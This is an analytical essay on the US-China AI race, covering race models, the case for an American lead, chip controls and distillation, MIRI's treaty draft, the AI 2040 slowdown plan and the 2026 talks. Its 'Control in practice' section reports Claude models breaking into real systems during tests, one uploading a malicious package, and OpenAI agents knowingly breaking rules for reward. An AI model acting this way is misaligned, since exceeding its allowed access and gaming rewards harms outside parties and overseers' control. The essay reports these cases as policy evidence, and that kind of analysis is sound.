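At maximum enmity, the runner-up gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will accept almost any risk to overtake. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, because the runner-up would then have to give up all precautions to win. When enmity is 0.5, losing is less bad for the runner-up, so the leader can be more careful.

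Both sides of the debate can use this result. A bigger lead makes disaster less likely, as advocates of racing would expect, but more enmity makes it more likely. If racing increased the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 60%.

In the model, knowing more can also raise the risk of disaster. Take two teams with maximum enmity whose capabilities could each be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows either team's capability, and about 67% if everybody knows both. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, qualifies this. Teams may cut corners if they discover they are close, but may compete less if they discover they are far apart.

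Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertainty about rivals' abilities and safety levels, and any differences in how much each team dislikes the others. The teams in their model also cannot steal from or attack each other, and the leader cannot use its lead to do research that makes AI safer. The model shows the direction of these pressures' effects, but its percentages are not estimates of the odds for the United States and China.

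### The case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly on safety grounds. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote in 2024, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. A country well ahead could use some of its lead for alignment work during an intelligence explosion, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. It could do neither with a rival close behind. Amodei also thought even a temporary advantage would be valuable to the democracies.

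Advocates of racing can also argue that alignment researchers need powerful AI, both to study and to help with the research. If superintelligence is coming anyway and people can learn to control it, an American slowdown might only turn a comfortable lead into a close race.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China does not attack, the Americans in control do not become dictators, and Washington wants to use its lead to work on safety. There is reason to doubt the last condition. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

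The lead may also be too short. In December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Both comparisons exclude any stronger unreleased models. But if the true lead is three months, an industry-wide pause as short as the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November would use up half of it.

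The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Kahl's article estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. This lead could matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a company with more chips could run more AI systems as researchers.

China can make up some of the difference through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), one US official said the US government sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outright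 theft is also a risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies generally rank at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only the top level would stop a determined major state.

Tighter controls could widen the lead. Chinese companies had been getting round the chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

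This is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's side because it comes from the developer of the model closest to the American ones. But it is a forecast, and the rule is too new to have shown results. In the Armstrong model, the rule would probably increase both the American lead and Chinese enmity.

Even a longer lead might not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that being one generation of AI ahead might achieve little, and that a country might need to be many generations ahead to dominate a rival. An intelligence explosion could create a lead that large, but it would also make losing control of the AI more likely.

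### Control in practice

A lead improves safety only if it gives developers enough time to learn to control their models. In 2026, the leading American companies had trouble controlling their existing models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

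Rendall and colleagues cite another 2026 case, involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards.

None of the four Claude cases amounted to loss of control, since Anthropic could still stop and correct its models. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and the misconfiguration was a human mistake. Advocates of racing can reasonably say that a lead would give companies time to fix such problems. But the intrusions happened at the companies that are supposed to win the race, with models far less capable than a superintelligence. If a superintelligence made the same kind of mistake, there might be no chance to correct it.

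Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in neither country's interest, but they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic, because no country is certain to race and each is less likely to race if the other holds back.

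## What do the critics propose instead, and what if one side refuses?

Critics of the race framing propose several alternatives. Some want the US and Chinese governments to talk more and study AI safety together. Others want the two governments to slow AI development under mutual inspection, or to stop all work that leads towards superintelligence. Proposals that require more of the two governments depend more on China keeping its word.

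### Talks and joint research

Talks are the least demanding proposal, because neither government has to give anything up. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, recommends holding official talks on military AI and making AI a top agenda item when the two presidents meet. It also recommends including more scientists in the unofficial dialogues that run alongside diplomacy.

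Joint research could start with verification, since both sides would have to trust the methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to check several kinds of AI agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to inspecting mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Harack argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Verification research also appeals to people who want an American lead. In one set of proposals, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre and extend its lead.

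### MIRI's draft agreement

The most demanding proposal is a halt to the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 MIRI, which expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of the executive council that runs the agreement and would recruit as many other states as possible.

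The coalition would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that anyone may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The ban would stop anyone from training a new model even on the scale of older ones such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

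Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so breaking the ban with a hidden cluster below that size would be slow.

Member states would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check whether their owners were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant features on the chips could later replace some of these inspections.

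Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years and need no approval. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or verification harder, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence of secret research.

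The coalition would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement. If one of those states worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then could turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording seems to allow sabotage or military force, so enforcing an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous race could itself lead to conflict.

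The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods used would work on superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. The agreement could also collapse if leaders suspected a secret project elsewhere and decided that building superintelligence themselves was the smaller risk.

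MIRI admits that its plan would give up the American lead, sacrifice useful AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. It also accepts that the political will does not yet exist, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement.

The draft may already be less effective than when it was written, because it restricts training but leaves people free to use existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of AI research, governments would have to restrict its use as well. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

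### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, published a less restrictive plan called *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in the launch post that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, and they present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

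As in MIRI's draft, both countries would declare their computing power and stop new training, but in this plan the stop would be temporary. From the early 2030s, companies would train new models under a shared ceiling on capability, which the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human minds and have AI systems of that level work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

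The two plans also disagree about research. MIRI would ban research that makes general AI more capable, while the AI Futures Project would make AI companies publish theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the latter plan, told Axios that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Openness would let dozens of companies catch up and let outsiders check their safety work, but it would also give better algorithms to anyone with hidden chips.

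Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan does not wait longer because arms control agreements tend to fall apart. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, stopped working properly in 2023 and expired in 2026. A longer delay would also give a secret project more time, while chips and algorithms improved.

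To deter cheating, each country would put its data centres where the other could disable them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, with chips that needed regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and China's would be in Canada. This arrangement addresses a danger created by the slowdown. Computing power would build up while the deal held, so if the deal collapsed, AI could advance much faster than it would have without one. Forethought argues that someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone can accept this danger, but that someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects chip shortages to slow AI down has more to lose.

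*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that such exposed data centres could tempt one side to strike first, or lead it to destroy them over a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for joint decisions. This is a serious gap because the two governments would have to agree every time they raised the ceiling.

### What if China cheats or refuses?

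The usual objection to all these plans is that China would take advantage of American restraint, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Three common replies each address a different part of the problem.

**Verification would expose cheating.** The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that training a leading model takes so many chips that the sites are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. But nobody has tried such a system, and Alexander says the monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare.

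This reply fails if better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI. Alexander concedes that if a university's computers were enough, no deal could work without trust, because anyone might be hiding a few such machines. He also says, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, that if production of consumer hardware approached about twice today's level, governments might have to cap it or redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

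Verification also does not help if China refuses to sign or openly breaks the agreement. MIRI acknowledges that a country with existing chips might build superintelligence before others could stop it.

**Each country has its own reason to hold back.** If neither could control superintelligence, both would be safer without it, which is why Katzke and Futerman expect countries to keep an agreement they trust. Alexander says China has a second reason, since it is behind and an enforced tie would be better than losing.

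If superintelligence proved controllable, this reply would fail, at least for the United States. China might still prefer a tie, but the Americans would be giving up a race they expected to win and a technology they could use. Until someone builds superintelligence, the outcome depends on what leaders believe about it. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that China has to become properly scared of AI too. The *Qiushi* warning suggests that some people close to the leadership already are.

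**Modest safety rules would reduce the American lead only slightly.** This reply does not depend on China. In the 2025 post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander looked at measures such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

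Alexander estimated that testing would cost a company about $25 million, or roughly 0.1% of the $25 billion or more it might spend training its next model. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would bring the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for future rules on outside audits and chip tracking. If the United States has 10 times as much computing power as China, the combined 2% cost reduces its effective lead to about 9.8 times.

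Alexander equates the tenfold lead in computing power with one or two years of progress. If progress is steady, the rules would set the United States back only three to six days. Even if the delay were ten times longer than he estimates, it would be one or two months. The estimate assumes that computing power largely determines how good a model is and that the United States keeps its advantage in chips. Alexander thinks American chip export policy matters far more than the rules, since allowing sales of advanced chips to China could shrink the lead to about twofold.

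The argument is convincing for the laws he considered, but it does not apply to a slowdown or a halt, which would cost far more than 2%. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, rules this light would not prevent a catastrophe.

If China refused any deal, most of the American proposals would be similar. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, the AI Futures Project's fallback is for the United States to develop AI as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei's position is similar. The two disagree mainly about what to do first, since the AI Futures Project wants an immediate American pause to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and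 Amodei rejects a pause.

### What governments and companies have done

In September 2026, the month President Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, according to the Chinese account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control".

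Treasury Secretary Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. It is therefore unclear what the two sides committed to.

Amodei had set out his own plan on 12 September. AI companies would first let outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed.

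*We Must Pace the Frontier* asks for China's cooperation while treating China as a threat. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". By Bauschard's account, Amodei would let the democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) highlighted a passage in which Amodei also wanted to widen that lead over the next three to five years. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the newspaper that Amodei's rhetoric was "hostile" and contradicted the call for cooperation.

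A 2026 reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, makes a similar complaint. It cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats, though the writer concedes that the study did not test political leaders.

In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. He still supports coordination with China alongside export controls, and praises the new incident hotline. He also announces that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six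 Weeks*, he calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks it is slightly more. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay is therefore a precaution that sacrifices little progress, and it is poor evidence that a company can slow down substantially without losing ground to China.

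Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months.

Critics such as Harding say describing AI as a race leaves less room for cooperation. It did not prevent talks in 2026, since Trump was still using that language in the month his government announced the dialogue with China. But talks are the least demanding form of cooperation. Neither government has announced inspections of its data centres, limits on training or restrictions on research.

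Race talk may be part of the reason, because leaders who tell voters that AI decides who wins will find it hard to then let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. MIRI's explanation is that neither government is worried enough about superintelligence to stop. We can't tell from the 2026 talks which explanation is right, because American leaders kept talking about a race throughout.
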